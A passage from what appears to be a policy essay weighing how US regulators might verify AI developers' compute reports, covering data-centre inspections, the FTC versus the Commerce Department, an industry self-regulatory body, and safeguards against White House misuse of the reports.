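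Operators' best objection would be that inspections create a security risk. A large data centre may hold the trained parameters of models worth billions of dollars, and a spy posing as an inspector could do far more damage than a false compute report would. The law could require security checks for inspectors and forbid them to connect their own devices to the operator's network or copy a model. Inspectors could instead read logs on the operator's computers with its staff present. These limits would reduce the risk but make it easier for the operator to show inspectors false data, so they would need to check what they saw against suppliers' records and the meter.

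Dispensing with the warrant would invite a dispute over whether AI computing is closely regulated, and would remove a judge's check on political misuse.

### Choosing an agency

The FTC has the most experience with the legal tools, since its lawyers already write 6(b) orders, negotiate CIDs and defend both in court. But they have less experience with AI chips, and the Media Matters case would make some developers doubt the agency's motives. Chairman Ferguson's role on the Super Intelligence Force also ties him closely to the White House.

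The Commerce Department knows more about the hardware. Its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces chip export rules and would have run the 2024 reporting scheme, but it is short of resources. Avellar and Grunewald report that the administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, and they don't expect even that to be enough. *US Struggles to Tame Runaway AI*, from the newsletter The AI Report, puts Commerce's separate AI oversight team at 30 people with a budget of $15 million, but gives no source for the figures.

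The Commerce Department isn't clearly more independent than the FTC. Staff at its AI standards centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If that office could see every developer's compute reports, it might learn when a critic of the administration was about to release a model.

The industry could also check itself. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises a similar body for American stockbrokers. An AI organisation could hire engineers at industry salaries, but developers would be paying for their own inspector. Smaller companies might also fear that their largest competitors would control it and see their figures.

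The law professor Zephyr Teachout distrusts any regulator that deals only with AI. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that AI companies are asking for such a regulator, along with immunity from laws against collusion and an end to state rules, to escape ordinary law. Her concern applies less to an office that only checks compute figures, if Congress leaves the powers of the states and other agencies intact. The office could even help California and New York by telling them, in confidence, which developers had crossed their thresholds.

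Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for mandatory incident reporting backed by a power to investigate, because he thinks voluntary reporting has not been enough. The same reasoning applies to compute, and on balance Commerce looks like the better place for that power. An agency can hire lawyers who know how to write a CID more easily than it can build years of knowledge about who buys, sells and resells AI chips. Congress could copy a provision of the Defense Production Act that, according to LawAI, lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service rules and pay them more.

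Commerce would need more protection from political pressure than it has now. Congress could put compute verification under a director with a fixed term, restrict White House access to individual companies' reports and require the office to publish how many demands and inspections each developer received. A director could still favour some companies, but the published counts would make this easier to see.
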